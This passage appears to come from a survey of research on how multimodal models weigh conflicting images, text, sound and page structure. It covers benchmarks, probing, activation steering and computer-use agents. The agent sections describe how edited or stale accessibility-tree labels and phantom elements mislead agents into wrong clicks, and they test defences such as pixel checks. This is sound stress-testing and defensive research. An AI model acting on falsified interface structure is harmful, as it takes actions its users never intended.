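"Sun" is correct if the model is asked to describe the picture, but wrong if it is asked about wolves in general. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, therefore asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. In one example, a model was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image and name the rind's usual colour, but it answered "red" instead of "green". In another, the model was shown a horse with the wrong number of legs and told to consider only the image, but it gave the usual answer, four.

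The benchmark has 3,049 such items about colour, setting, count, size and weight. A model scores on an item only if it prefers the correct answer under both instructions. Six small models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families averaged 14.7%. They averaged 43.4% when a sentence stating the same odd fact replaced the picture.

Most of this gap appears when the models are told to use the evidence. They followed a sentence in 73.9% of cases but a picture in only 45.7%. They were about equally good at ignoring sentences (69.5%) and pictures (68.9%). The comparison favours text because the sentence states the answer outright, whereas a picture of a pencil outweighing a basketball on a scale requires an inference.

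### Read correctly and then overruled?

The error about the horse could be a failure of perception or of weighting. To test whether information about extra or missing legs is lost inside the model, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct pictures of animals from the model's states at the image positions after the last layer. They trained the reconstruction program only on ordinary photos, so it had not learned to draw animals with the wrong number of legs. Human reviewers found the unusual leg count in 93.4 to 97.8% of the reconstructions, although the three models answered almost none of the questions about the legs correctly.

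So the model still represented the legs in some form. But a drawing with five legs does not show that the model had computed the number five, and information at the picture's positions may not reach the last position, which produces the answer. The failure may occur after the model encodes the picture but before it weighs the evidence.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, go further and argue that models read such pictures correctly but then answer from memory. They tested ten open models from older families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 photos of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. For each photo, they measured how much the model's internal state differed from its state when shown the same object in its normal colour. A large difference means the model has registered the change.

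If failures came from poor vision, this difference should be smaller when the model answers "yellow" than when it answers "blue". In six of the ten models, the difference did not change by a statistically significant amount between the two answers. In three others, it was larger when the model got the colour wrong. Only LLaVA-v1.5-7B fitted the poor-vision explanation, with a difference about 16% smaller in its failures. Probes could also recover the colour from the early layers about as well for failures as for successes.

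Two other results in the paper are weaker evidence than they appear. Across seven models, the gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer correlated with success (0.847), while the strength of the visual signal did not correlate significantly. The scores at the last layer determine whether a model succeeds, so the first correlation holds almost by definition.

In the patching experiment, the team showed a model the blue banana and, at one layer, replaced its states with those from a run with a yellow one. Replacing the states at every position changed 60 to 84% of all answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. But the later layers receive only these states, so a model should then answer roughly as it would for a yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers choose. The result therefore does not show where in the model the conflict is settled.

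Swapping only the picture's positions had almost the full effect in seven of nine models, so the colour information had largely stayed at those positions up to that layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap had 70% of the full effect, which suggests that some of the information had already moved elsewhere.

Swapping the last position alone changed at most 1% of answers to the usual colour. This seems to contradict other studies, since Hua and colleagues changed many answers by intervening there, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) chooses the last position because earlier work found it especially important. The single swap may have had little effect because it leaves the picture's positions untouched, so heads in later layers can read the blue from them again.

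The choice of photos also limits the claim. They come from the dataset of *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which changed each object's hue but kept its texture and shading, and avoided colour pairs that are easy to confuse, such as red and orange. Models should find such colours easy to see. Li and colleagues likewise restrict their conclusion to coarse attributes and accept that image encoders discard fine textures and small objects. Their redrawn pictures had also lost much of the fine texture.

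There is a further difficulty, which is that a probe can find evidence in a model without showing that the evidence is strong. *Beyond Modality Preference* gives an example with Qwen3-VL-8B and photos from the MC2 benchmark:

| Photo | Correct from the photo alone | Followed the photo against a false text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% |
| Light blur | 84.1% | 40.0% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% |
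| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% |

With medium blur, the model still reads most photos correctly, but when a photo conflicts with false text, it gives the text's answer 74% of the time. These errors aren't necessarily weighting failures, because the blur may have weakened the photo's evidence, as in the experiments that fitted two weights.

There is good evidence that models register the colour of a boldly coloured banana even when they answer wrongly. For small print, fine detail and blurred photos, weak image encoding is still likely to be part of the cause of errors, and the probes do not rule it out.

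### Steering the preference from inside

*Beyond Modality Preference* reports some of the largest effects from changing a model's internal activity. The researchers looked for attention heads that moved the answer towards the picture when given activity from a picture-only run, and towards the text when given activity from a text-only run. They needed only ten examples to choose 30 of these "arbitration heads" from more than a thousand candidates. While the model answered, they raised these heads' attention to one modality and lowered it to the other.

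The table gives the results on MC2, where every text is false. The "alone" columns show how often a model gave a modality's answer when it received only that modality.

| Model | Picture's answer, unsteered | Steered to picture | Picture alone | Text's answer, unsteered | Steered to text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 42.2% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 59.8% | 84.4% | 55.3% | 80.6% | 87.3% |
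| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% | 61.0% | 86.8% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 51.7% | 82.5% | 56.8% | 86.0% | 85.8% |

Steering towards the text came within 7 points of giving the model only the text, while steering towards the picture fell 6 to 31 points short of giving it only the picture. Three of the four models already favoured the text, which fits a finding in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) that it is far easier to strengthen a model's existing preference than to reverse it.

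The choice of heads mattered, since changing 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B left its rate of following the picture at 47.5%. An instruction to follow the picture raised the rate only to 61.1%. But the intervention is drastic. In the top-ranked head, it multiplies the weight of a picture patch relative to a word of text by about e^60, so that head uses almost none of the text, though the model can still process the text through its other heads.

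Other methods had smaller effects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models and learned a single direction in the internal state that separates following the picture from following memory. Setting the original models' position along this direction, without any written instruction, raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Fine-tuning alone reached 52.7% but brought little improvement on questions about weight. The CLEVR-CONFLICT researchers also found a vector that pushes a model towards either the image or the text without retraining.

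Nooralahzadeh and colleagues improved the accuracy of three models on recoloured objects by 1.4 to 3.8 points, from baselines of 83.6 to 88.4%. Of InternVL2's 293 answers, one method corrected 16 and made 6 correct ones wrong, while a more selective method corrected 14 and made 3 wrong. Both methods worked best in an early layer. They gained at most 0.3 points at the layer where the logit lens showed the picture's answer becoming the leading answer, so the layer where a choice becomes visible can be a poor place to change it.

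### The preferred source and the right source

Steering the same 30 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B can make it give the picture's answer in 79.5% of conflicts or repeat the false text in 86.8%. According to the paper, someone outside the model has to specify which modality to trust, and when this is known, using that modality alone may be a strong alternative.

Always favouring the picture lowers accuracy when the text is true. A correct text raises Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.4% to 94.5%, while a false one reduces it to 47.3%. If the photos are always reliable, discarding the text improves accuracy only when more than about 19% of the texts are false. For the other three models, the threshold is between 14 and 18%.

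To keep the benefit of true texts, the researchers also tested a version that steers strongly only when the model's separate responses to the picture and the text disagree. The method in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) similarly intervenes only when it detects a conflict. This avoids much needless interference, but detecting a conflict between the caretaker's message and the photo does not show whether the message is wrong or the photo is an hour old.

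## Conflicts that involve sound

When a photo and a message disagree, audio from a microphone at the rear gate could support one of them or suggest a third answer. Omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound together, can face both situations. Researchers test these models with conflicts in which the text, image and sound each support a different answer.

### Three subjects in one example

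Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 such conflicts from six categories, including animals, vehicles and musical instruments. An item might combine the sentence "the bird is squawking" with a picture of a bus and the sound of a piano. The model must say what the example is mainly about and chooses among three labels, one for each modality. The researchers define preference as a conditional probability:

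preference for a modality = P(answer matches that modality | text, image and sound all conflict)

A model's preference for a modality is estimated by the share of items in which the model picks that modality's label, so a model with no preference would score about 33% for each of the three modalities.

Eight of the ten models followed the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the test, followed the picture in 72% and the text in 7%. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, followed the text in 52%. No model followed the sound in more than about a fifth of items, and Ming-Lite-Omni followed it in 1%. When the researchers compared the modalities in pairs, every model favoured pictures over text and sound, and text over sound.

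To explain the preference, Yan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict which modality the model would follow. In the first 30% of layers, the probes did little better than guessing. Their accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The researchers conclude that the preference emerges in the middle and late layers, but this does not explain why the model prefers pictures.

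The probes can also help detect errors. On a benchmark where a video may lead a model to report a sound that did not occur, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.89 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test has a weakness as a measure of how models weigh evidence, because a squawking bird, a bus and a piano can all be present at once. The modalities conflict only because the model has to name one main subject. A model may choose the bus on the assumption that pictures usually show the main subject, which is different from relying on a camera over a microphone when the two conflict about whether a gate is open.

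### When another modality helps

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied when an extra modality improves reasoning. They gave models small logic problems. For example, given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", a model should conclude that Bob is purple. The rules are always in text, while each fact is a written sentence, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. The team tested four small open models on 1,000 problems per condition, and each problem had four answer options.

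The table shows average accuracy when facts are spread across all three modalities, and how many percentage points it changes when the relevant facts are presented in one modality instead.

| Facts in the problem | Three modalities | Change from image only | Change from sound only | Change from text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each modality | 90.7% | +9.7 | +10.9 | −5.7 |
| A different fact in each, any of which is enough | 98.7% | +12.7 | +14.8 | +1.7 |
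| One useful fact, with distractions elsewhere | 70.3% | +5.0 | −4.4 | −24.2 |
| Three facts, all of them needed | 52.0% | −21.2 | −30.4 | −42.6 |

An extra modality helped most when it gave the model another complete way to reach the answer. Repeating a fact helped only if the model would otherwise have received it as a diagram or speech. Splitting a chain of reasoning across modalities, a condition not in the table, lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

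The last row is the best evidence of a problem in combining modalities. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 87.5% with three diagrams to 49.9% when speech and text replaced two of them. If the models were only bad at reading diagrams, this change should have helped. Asking models to list all the facts before reasoning from them substantially improved accuracy on problems with one useful fact.

When each modality led to a different answer, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the speech in 44.6% of cases, the text in 37.6% and the diagram in 17.2%. The same model favoured pictures and mostly passed over sound in the test by Yan and colleagues. The likeliest reason is that their recordings contained animals, engines and instruments, while these contained spoken sentences, which the model understood almost as well as written ones. (The three conclusions in this test could also all be true together.)

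Baichuan-Omni-1.5's preference for diagrams is harder to explain by how accurately it reads each modality. It followed the diagram in 49.0% of conflicts and the text in 33.7%, even though on problems with distractions it scored only 60.2% from diagrams, compared with 94.8% from text.

### Cheerful words in an unhappy voice

A speaker's tone can conflict with their words. In one video clip, a speaker says sarcastically that there is no place they would rather be. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell that such a speaker's sentiment is negative.

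They first trained a small model, built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, to combine features of the transcript, voice and face. They tested it on four collections of clips, two in English and two in Chinese. A clip counted as a conflict if the words alone clearly suggested the wrong sentiment while the voice or face alone clearly suggested the right one. People judged this for the Chinese clips, and models each trained on a single modality judged it for the English ones.

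| Collection | Conflict clips | Correct when modalities agree | Correct in conflicts | Correct in conflicts without text | Correct on all clips without text | Correct on all clips with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI (English) | 36 | 94.7% | 22.2% | 63.0% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| CMU-MOSEI (English) | 20 | 97.8% | 16.7% | 86.7% | 67.3% | 84.3% |
| CH-SIMS (Chinese) | 31 | 89.6% | 38.7% | 68.8% | 70.4% | 77.0% |
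| CH-SIMSv2 (Chinese) | 73 | 93.7% | 59.4% | 83.1% | 72.9% | 78.7% |

These results point to a weighting failure because the same model could often interpret the voice and face correctly, but gave the wrong answer when it also received the words.

But the words may deserve more weight in general. On CMU-MOSI, the model was right on only 53.9% of all clips when it used just voice and face, so preferring the text was reasonable. It did better on the conflicting clips partly because they were selected for having a clear and correct signal in the voice or face. CH-SIMSv2 gives stronger evidence that the model relies too much on text, since people labelled each modality and the model was nearly as accurate without the text as with the text alone. Even there, the words may have been the stronger evidence in some clips.

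When the researchers let the voice and face override the combined answer if they clearly disagreed with the text, accuracy on the CH-SIMSv2 conflicts rose from 58.6% to 72.3%, but accuracy on clips where the modalities agreed fell from 93.7% to 86.8%.

The team also tested ready-made models on 900 clips that people had checked. In 620 clips the words are misleading, and in the other 280 the words are right but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

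| Model and input | Correct when words mislead | Correct when face or gesture misleads |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, silent video | 67.7% | 60.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, silent video and transcript | 21.6% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, silent video | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, sound only | 21.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video with sound | 28.7% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript only | 3.1% | 99.3% |

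Adding sound to the silent video changed Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers almost as much as adding a transcript changed InternVL3's, even though Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received no written words. It seems to have relied mainly on the words in the speech and made little use of the tone.

The clips overstate how often this goes wrong, because the team kept a clip with misleading words only if at least three of four text-only models misread its transcript. The transcript lowered InternVL3's accuracy by 46 points on those clips and raised it by 38 points on the others. In a mixture of the two kinds, it would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 45% of the clips had misleading words.

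A high score on the first kind of clip alone would not prove that a model uses the voice or face either, because reversing every answer of a text-only model gave 94.4% on those clips and 0.7% on the others.

### A recording and its false transcript

In the dataset ALME, a written transcript changes one element of what a speaker says, such as "three cats" to "five cats", so the conflict is over words rather than tone. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested four models on 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard, so following the text was always an error.

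| Model | Correct from sound alone | Correct with a true transcript | Followed the false transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 97.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 98.6% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox v0.6 (8B) | 82.2% | 86.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Mishearing explains only part of this. Each question has two options, so a model that guesses whenever it cannot make out the key word will be right about half the time. If Gemini does this, its 2.8% error rate means it missed about 5.6% of the key words. Even if it followed the transcript in all those cases, 11 points would remain unexplained. By the same calculation, mishearing could explain up to 44 of Qwen2-Audio's 63 points.

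Billa then replaced each recording with a transcript made by the speech recogniser Whisper, using only cases where Whisper got the key word right. The models now chose between two texts, and were given the same information about which to trust. Gemini followed the false text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. The models could follow the instruction, but did so much less reliably when the trusted source was a recording.

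The effect also varied between languages, and accuracy from sound does not explain the difference. Gemini followed the false transcript in 8.1% of English cases and 31.8% of Chinese cases, though its accuracy from sound alone was 97.7% in English and 96.2% in Chinese.

How the prompt described the false transcript strongly affected how often Gemini followed it. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the transcript in 19.0% of cases when the prompt said it might contain errors, 7.9% when the prompt said to ignore it completely, and 3.8% when the prompt called it deliberately corrupted. This is some evidence that a model responds to a source's stated credibility, which the experiments with blur and scrambled words did not test.

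Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33.0%. The model may have copied the false transcript that was already in the prompt. Listing the facts first worked in the logic problems, where no modality contained a false version of the content in another.

Descriptions can have an even stronger effect than transcripts. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) paired recordings with true, false and irrelevant descriptions in 3,000 samples. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy fell from 87.8% with no description to 1.7% with a false one. Audio-Flamingo2 was the most resistant, with accuracy falling from 68.0% to 35.3%. The prompt included a warning that descriptions might be inaccurate, but no instruction to trust the sound.

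The same study shows that poor encoding matters for some tasks. Seven models recognised emotion in speech correctly in only 24.5% to 49.9% of cases when given no description. With accuracy that low, much of their reliance on text could be reasonable.

### Poorly encoded or underweighted?

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox using synthetic-speech conflicts based on ALME. They identified the components each model uses for text and for sound, then disabled the text components. Across four kinds of conflict, the share of answers that followed the sound rose from 33–44% to 67–85% in Qwen2-Audio, and from 18–37% to 81–95% in Ultravox.

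Cho and colleagues conclude that the text pathway suppresses intact information about the sound. Their experiment shows that much of this information survives, but any model that weighs two sources, even a calibrated one, would move towards one when the other is removed. Recovering the sound information therefore does not prove that the model gave sound too little weight.

The order of the inputs also affected Qwen2-Audio, which followed the text in about 70% of conflicts when the text came last, but in only 47% to 50% when the sound came last. Ultravox favoured the text in both orders.

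Further training can also make the cause look clearer than it is. Billa trained Ultravox's language model on conflicts in which the recording was right. On new kinds of conflict, the model then followed false transcripts 25.5% of the time, down from 49.4%. But its accuracy from sound alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, close to guessing. It may have learned to choose the option that contradicts a transcript marked as unreliable, which requires little listening. The training also included no questions with sound alone, so the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the drop.

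Poor encoding cannot fully explain the problem with clear speech in the stronger models, and underweighting is a plausible cause of the rest. Poor encoding is probably a large part of the problem for emotion in the voice. Either cause could produce the low shares for barks and engines in the three-way test, because a model could recognise a sound and still give it little weight.

As with photos, high accuracy from sound alone does not show how strong the evidence is, so even for speech it cannot show whether a model underweights sound. The method that Barua and colleagues used for images could test this, with noise added to the recording instead of blur. If sound and text had equal weights, the model would be favouring text because it supplies stronger evidence, and better sound encoding would help. If sound had a lower weight at every level of noise, the model would be underweighting it.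 The test should treat words, tone and other noises separately, because Qwen2.5-Omni's behaviour suggests that a single weight for sound would hide large differences between them.

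## Computer-use agents whose screenshot and page code disagree

An agent that operates a computer may receive two conflicting accounts of the same screen. One is a screenshot. The other is the page structure, a text description such as the page's code or its accessibility tree. Browsers and operating systems provide the accessibility tree for tools such as screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind users. The tree lists buttons, fields and labels with their roles, names and current values.

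A page's accessibility tree is much shorter than its code. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, draws on a year of running his company's browser agent and describes a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines in the tree. The agent can type into the field by giving its number in the tree, which is easier than finding it on a screenshot. Small targets, such as calendar days 24 pixels wide, are hard to hit from a screenshot. Vardanyan's agent gets a new tree after every action, but the tree leaves out charts and drawing canvases, so the agent requests a screenshot when the tree is not enough.

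Current agents differ in which views of the screen they receive. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with screenshots only, partly because accessibility trees can be incomplete or unavailable. An agent that sees only screenshots cannot encounter a conflict between them and the page structure. Other systems send both views or let the model choose. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) let four models choose freely. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree, Grok 4.7 made 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 made only 6% that way and otherwise used screenshots, mouse and keyboard. These shares show which view each model tended to use, but not which it would rely on if the two disagreed.

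### Why the two views drift apart

The screenshot and page code can disagree without any attacker. Software may save the page structure a moment before it takes the screenshot, and a share price, clock or counter can change in between. The numbers assigned to page elements also go out of date. Vardanyan describes how a "Delete" button can replace a "Cancel" button and take its number, 10, when the page redraws.

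A page can also change after the agent has received both views. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning. All ten failed with at least one of three kinds of change. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks. Weighing the screenshot and the page structure better would not help, because neither contains the new price.

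The screenshot and an app's structure can also disagree because the structure lists an element, such as a button, that the screen does not show. In *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*, Li, Tragut and colleagues (2022) had people annotate 59,555 Android screens from Rico, a collection made in 2017. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.6% of the elements in these annotations have no valid visual counterpart, and that such elements occur on 37.4% of screens.

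These figures may be too high. When two people checked 250 elements that the annotations marked as invalid or as background, they agreed that only 114 were absent from the screen. The 250 were not a random sample, so the figures can't be corrected from this check. The tree also has gaps. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports that it contains placeholders for pop-up windows without the elements they stand for.

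Labels are often missing. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted the labels that developers supply for elements without visible text. In Rico, 17.7% of the elements that needed a label had one, compared with 57.3% in AndroidControl, a collection from 2024. Coverage was lowest for text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, at 2.2% in Rico and 27.2% in AndroidControl. Of the existing labels, 10.3% in Rico and 1.9% in AndroidControl were uninformative, such as "button" or "image". The collections cover different apps and used different capture methods, so the comparison does not show that apps improved over time. True coverage is somewhat higher than these figures because some of the unlabelled images are decorative and need no label.

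A missing label adds nothing to the log-odds, so it creates no conflict, and a calibrated agent would rely on the screenshot. A false or outdated label adds evidence for the wrong answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for missing and uninformative descriptions, so a fluent but false one would pass their test, and their figures don't measure how often labels mislead.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

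Zhang and colleagues tested how models respond when the screenshot and page code conflict. Their benchmark has 735 questions, each about one element on a real screen. In 230, the team edited the page structure. Another 225 use conflicts from 38 unedited live websites, 250 concern possible hidden elements on Android, and 30 use ordinary visible controls as a check.

In one edited probe, a highlighted button on a web page reads "Reservations" in the screenshot, but researchers changed its text in the page code to "Budget Truck". The model must say which of the two the button reads. It answers with the screenshot alone, the page code alone, both in agreement, and both in conflict. Only one view changes at a time, so if the model answers "Reservations" when the views agree and "Budget Truck" after the edit, the edit caused the change.

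The main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap, the share of correctly seen values that a model gives up for the page structure:

gap = probes read correctly from the screenshot alone but answered with the structure's value in the conflict ÷ all probes read correctly from the screenshot alone

GPT-5.4, for example, read 111 of 120 web texts correctly from the screenshot. When the page structure conflicted with the screenshot, it gave the page structure's answer for 57 of those 111, a gap of 0.51.

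| Model | Accuracy, screenshot only | Followed the structure in conflict | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Every model had a clear gap, and the larger Qwen model's was more than twice the smaller one's. The exact values are uncertain because many of the 120 probes share a website. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs from 0.17 to 0.45, and for GPT-5.4 from 0.42 to 0.61. The study appeared in July 2026 and includes no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5.4. Shen et al. and Wang et al. tested newer models, but measured whether they completed tasks, without making the screenshot and page code disagree.

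A model might get the screenshot question right by guessing from the rest of the page. To rule this out, the team showed the four open models a tight crop of the element and recalculated the gap using only the probes the models answered correctly from the crop. The gap hardly changed, and for Qwen3-VL-30B it rose to 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models read the right value and then override it. The gap shows that most of these errors are not simple misreadings. But like the accuracy tests with photos and sound, it cannot show that the models give the structure too much weight, because the team did not measure how strong the evidence from each view was.

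Two people who saw both views for 120 of the probes chose the structure's value only 3% of the time, but their task was to pick the value on the screen, whereas the models received a neutral prompt. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. When a cue indicated that the structure was stale, it followed the structure in 8% of conflicts, down from 55%. So GPT-5.4 can discount the page structure when given a reason to, much as Gemini followed a false transcript less often when the prompt called the transcript corrupted.

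### Icons, switches and missing buttons

The models behaved differently when the question was about the kind of element. In 50 Android probes, the screen showed an icon, picture or switch, but the structure listed a text label. Five of the seven models followed the screenshot in 80% to 98% of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 nano did so in 42% and OS-Atlas-7B in 40%, although both could usually recognise the icons. OS-Atlas had been trained to act on written lists of screen elements, and the researchers think this training taught it to rely on them. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model with this training.

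Results for 60 icons and labels in desktop programs were more mixed, partly because the questions were less clear. Many toolbar buttons have both an icon and a text label, and the annotators often disagreed about which to count. On the 46 items where they agreed with the intended answer, GPT-5.4 followed the structure in 13% of conflicts, compared with 32% across all 60 items, and GPT-4o did so in 4%, compared with 23%. Much of the apparent error in these two models therefore came from ambiguous items. InternVL3-8B still followed the structure in 74% of conflicts.

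For the 114 hidden elements that both auditors had confirmed as absent, the question was whether the element was visible.

| Model | Noticed the absence, screenshot only | Reported the element as visible, both views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 99% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 94% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75% | 19% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed more than half of the absent elements even without the page structure, so perception was part of its problem. InternVL3-8B usually noticed that an element was missing, but changed its answer in 93% of those cases once the structure listed it. Qwen3-VL-30B almost never changed its answer, yet it had one of the largest gaps for text, so a model that correctly doubts whether a button exists may still copy the wrong text for a real button.

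### Outdated values on live websites

To find unedited conflicts, the team used a crawler to search live websites for elements whose hidden description or title differed from the visible text. For changing values, the crawler saved the page code, waited for a fixed time and then took the screenshot. Of the 225 conflicts, 182 remained after annotators confirmed the visible value.

| Model | Followed a differing description | Followed a differing title | Followed an outdated value |
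|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |

The models almost always ignored descriptions and titles that differed from the visible text. An outdated price is harder to dismiss because it is a believable value for the field in the question. The last column is based on 42 conflicts from 11 sites, so the true rate for InternVL3-8B could plausibly be as low as 75%. The crawler kept only elements that disagreed and created the outdated values by waiting, so the results show how these models handle such conflicts but not how often an agent will meet them.

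The team also tested which part of the page structure caused the errors with edited web text. In cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the structure, they blanked out the model's internal representation of the false value. The model then returned to the screenshot's answer 63% of the time, compared with only 3% when they blanked out an equal number of random pieces of the structure. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 30% and 8%. The false value itself therefore causes many of the errors, and the surrounding code matters less. Like the earlier experiments on model internals, this doesn't show that the models gave the value too much weight.

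For the desktop icons, blanking the false value changed only 5% of answers, about the same as random blanking. This fits the idea that models copy strings when asked about text but answer questions about icons in some other way.

### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues then test models as agents in AndroidWorld, an Android phone emulator, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. The agent receives a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and coordinates, and must click the element with a given label. To create a conflict, the team swaps the text of the correct element with that of another in the list, but leaves the screenshot and coordinates unchanged.

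Three general open models erred in at most 5% of cases when the screenshot and page code agreed, and in 91% to 100% when they conflicted. When the researchers carried out 36 of the wrong taps on an emulator, 25 opened a different page from the correct tap.

These error rates are higher than the gaps for belief, and the way an agent gives its answer probably explains much of the difference. An agent that correctly sees the "Reservations" button must still find its number in a list that puts the word beside another number. To do so, it has to ignore the text and match positions. Zhang and colleagues varied the answer format for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same Android screens:

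| How the agent names its target | Followed the structure in conflict | Errors when the views agree |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 43% |
| Element identifier | 64% | 12% |
| Number in the list | 90% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% |

Coordinates protect the agent from false text, but this model often missed its target when it used them. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, two agents trained to give coordinates, did better and followed the false structure in only 2% to 7% of conflicts. Their total error rates were 5% and 11% on the web tasks and 36% and 20% on Android. But coordinates do not help with every kind of false entry. When the list included an added element that was not on the screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked on its supposed position in 84% of cases.

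GPT-5.4 had followed the page structure in 66 of the 120 text conflicts and the screenshot in 54. When a test required it to click, it chose a wrong element in 65% of the first group and 26% of the second. In all the remaining cases it reported that it could not find the target. Correctly believing the screenshot therefore made wrong clicks less likely but did not enable the model to complete the task.

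The researchers also gave each model 62 short tasks of up to six clicks, with a conflict only at the first step. The success rate fell from 77–86% to 21–29%. Agents that followed the false structure recovered in 41–63% of cases when the task normally needed only one click, but in at most 3% when it needed two or more. The wrong click had changed the page, and accurate views afterwards rarely helped the agent recover.

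Nearly half of these tasks involved clicking buttons in a set order. A wrong first click in such a task may be impossible to undo, whereas a person booking travel can usually press the back button. The low recovery rate may therefore be due as much to mistakes that can't be undone as to the agents' failure to notice them.

### Checking the pixels before clicking

The study compares undefended agents with three remedies. The simplest is an instruction to give the screenshot priority. The certificate check crops the proposed element from the screenshot and asks the model whether the crop shows the target. If it doesn't, the agent refuses to click. The consistency gate runs the same check, but if the element fails, it searches the other elements for one that does show the target in the screenshot. If the list puts "Reservations" beside the wrong button, the gate should reject that button and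 find the one that visibly reads "Reservations".

The table gives the ranges for four open models on the web tasks. Refusals count as errors.

| Remedy | Errors, swapped text | Clicked the falsely labelled element | Errors, hidden element | Clicked the hidden element | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% | 76–99% | 69–95% | 0 |
| Instruction | 95–100% | 92–97% | 73–99% | 63–95% | 0 |
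| Certificate check | 96–100% | 22–38% | 79–99% | 0% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 56–75% | 28–43% | 46–66% | 3–7% | 1.8–2.0 |

The certificate check prevented most wrong clicks, but the agents refused to act in 59% to 77% of the swapped-text conflicts, so they completed no more tasks than before. When the two views matched, the check also caused refusals, and errors rose to between 6% and 10% on the web tasks and to as much as 48% on Android.

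Only the gate reduced both wrong clicks and failed tasks, and it changed the error rate by no more than four points when the screenshot and page code matched. Agents with the gate still failed in more than half of the swapped-text conflicts. The gate worked less well on crowded Android screens, where it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per action and error rates remained at 68% to 94%. It takes each element's position from the page structure, so it would crop the wrong part of the screen if those coordinates were false.

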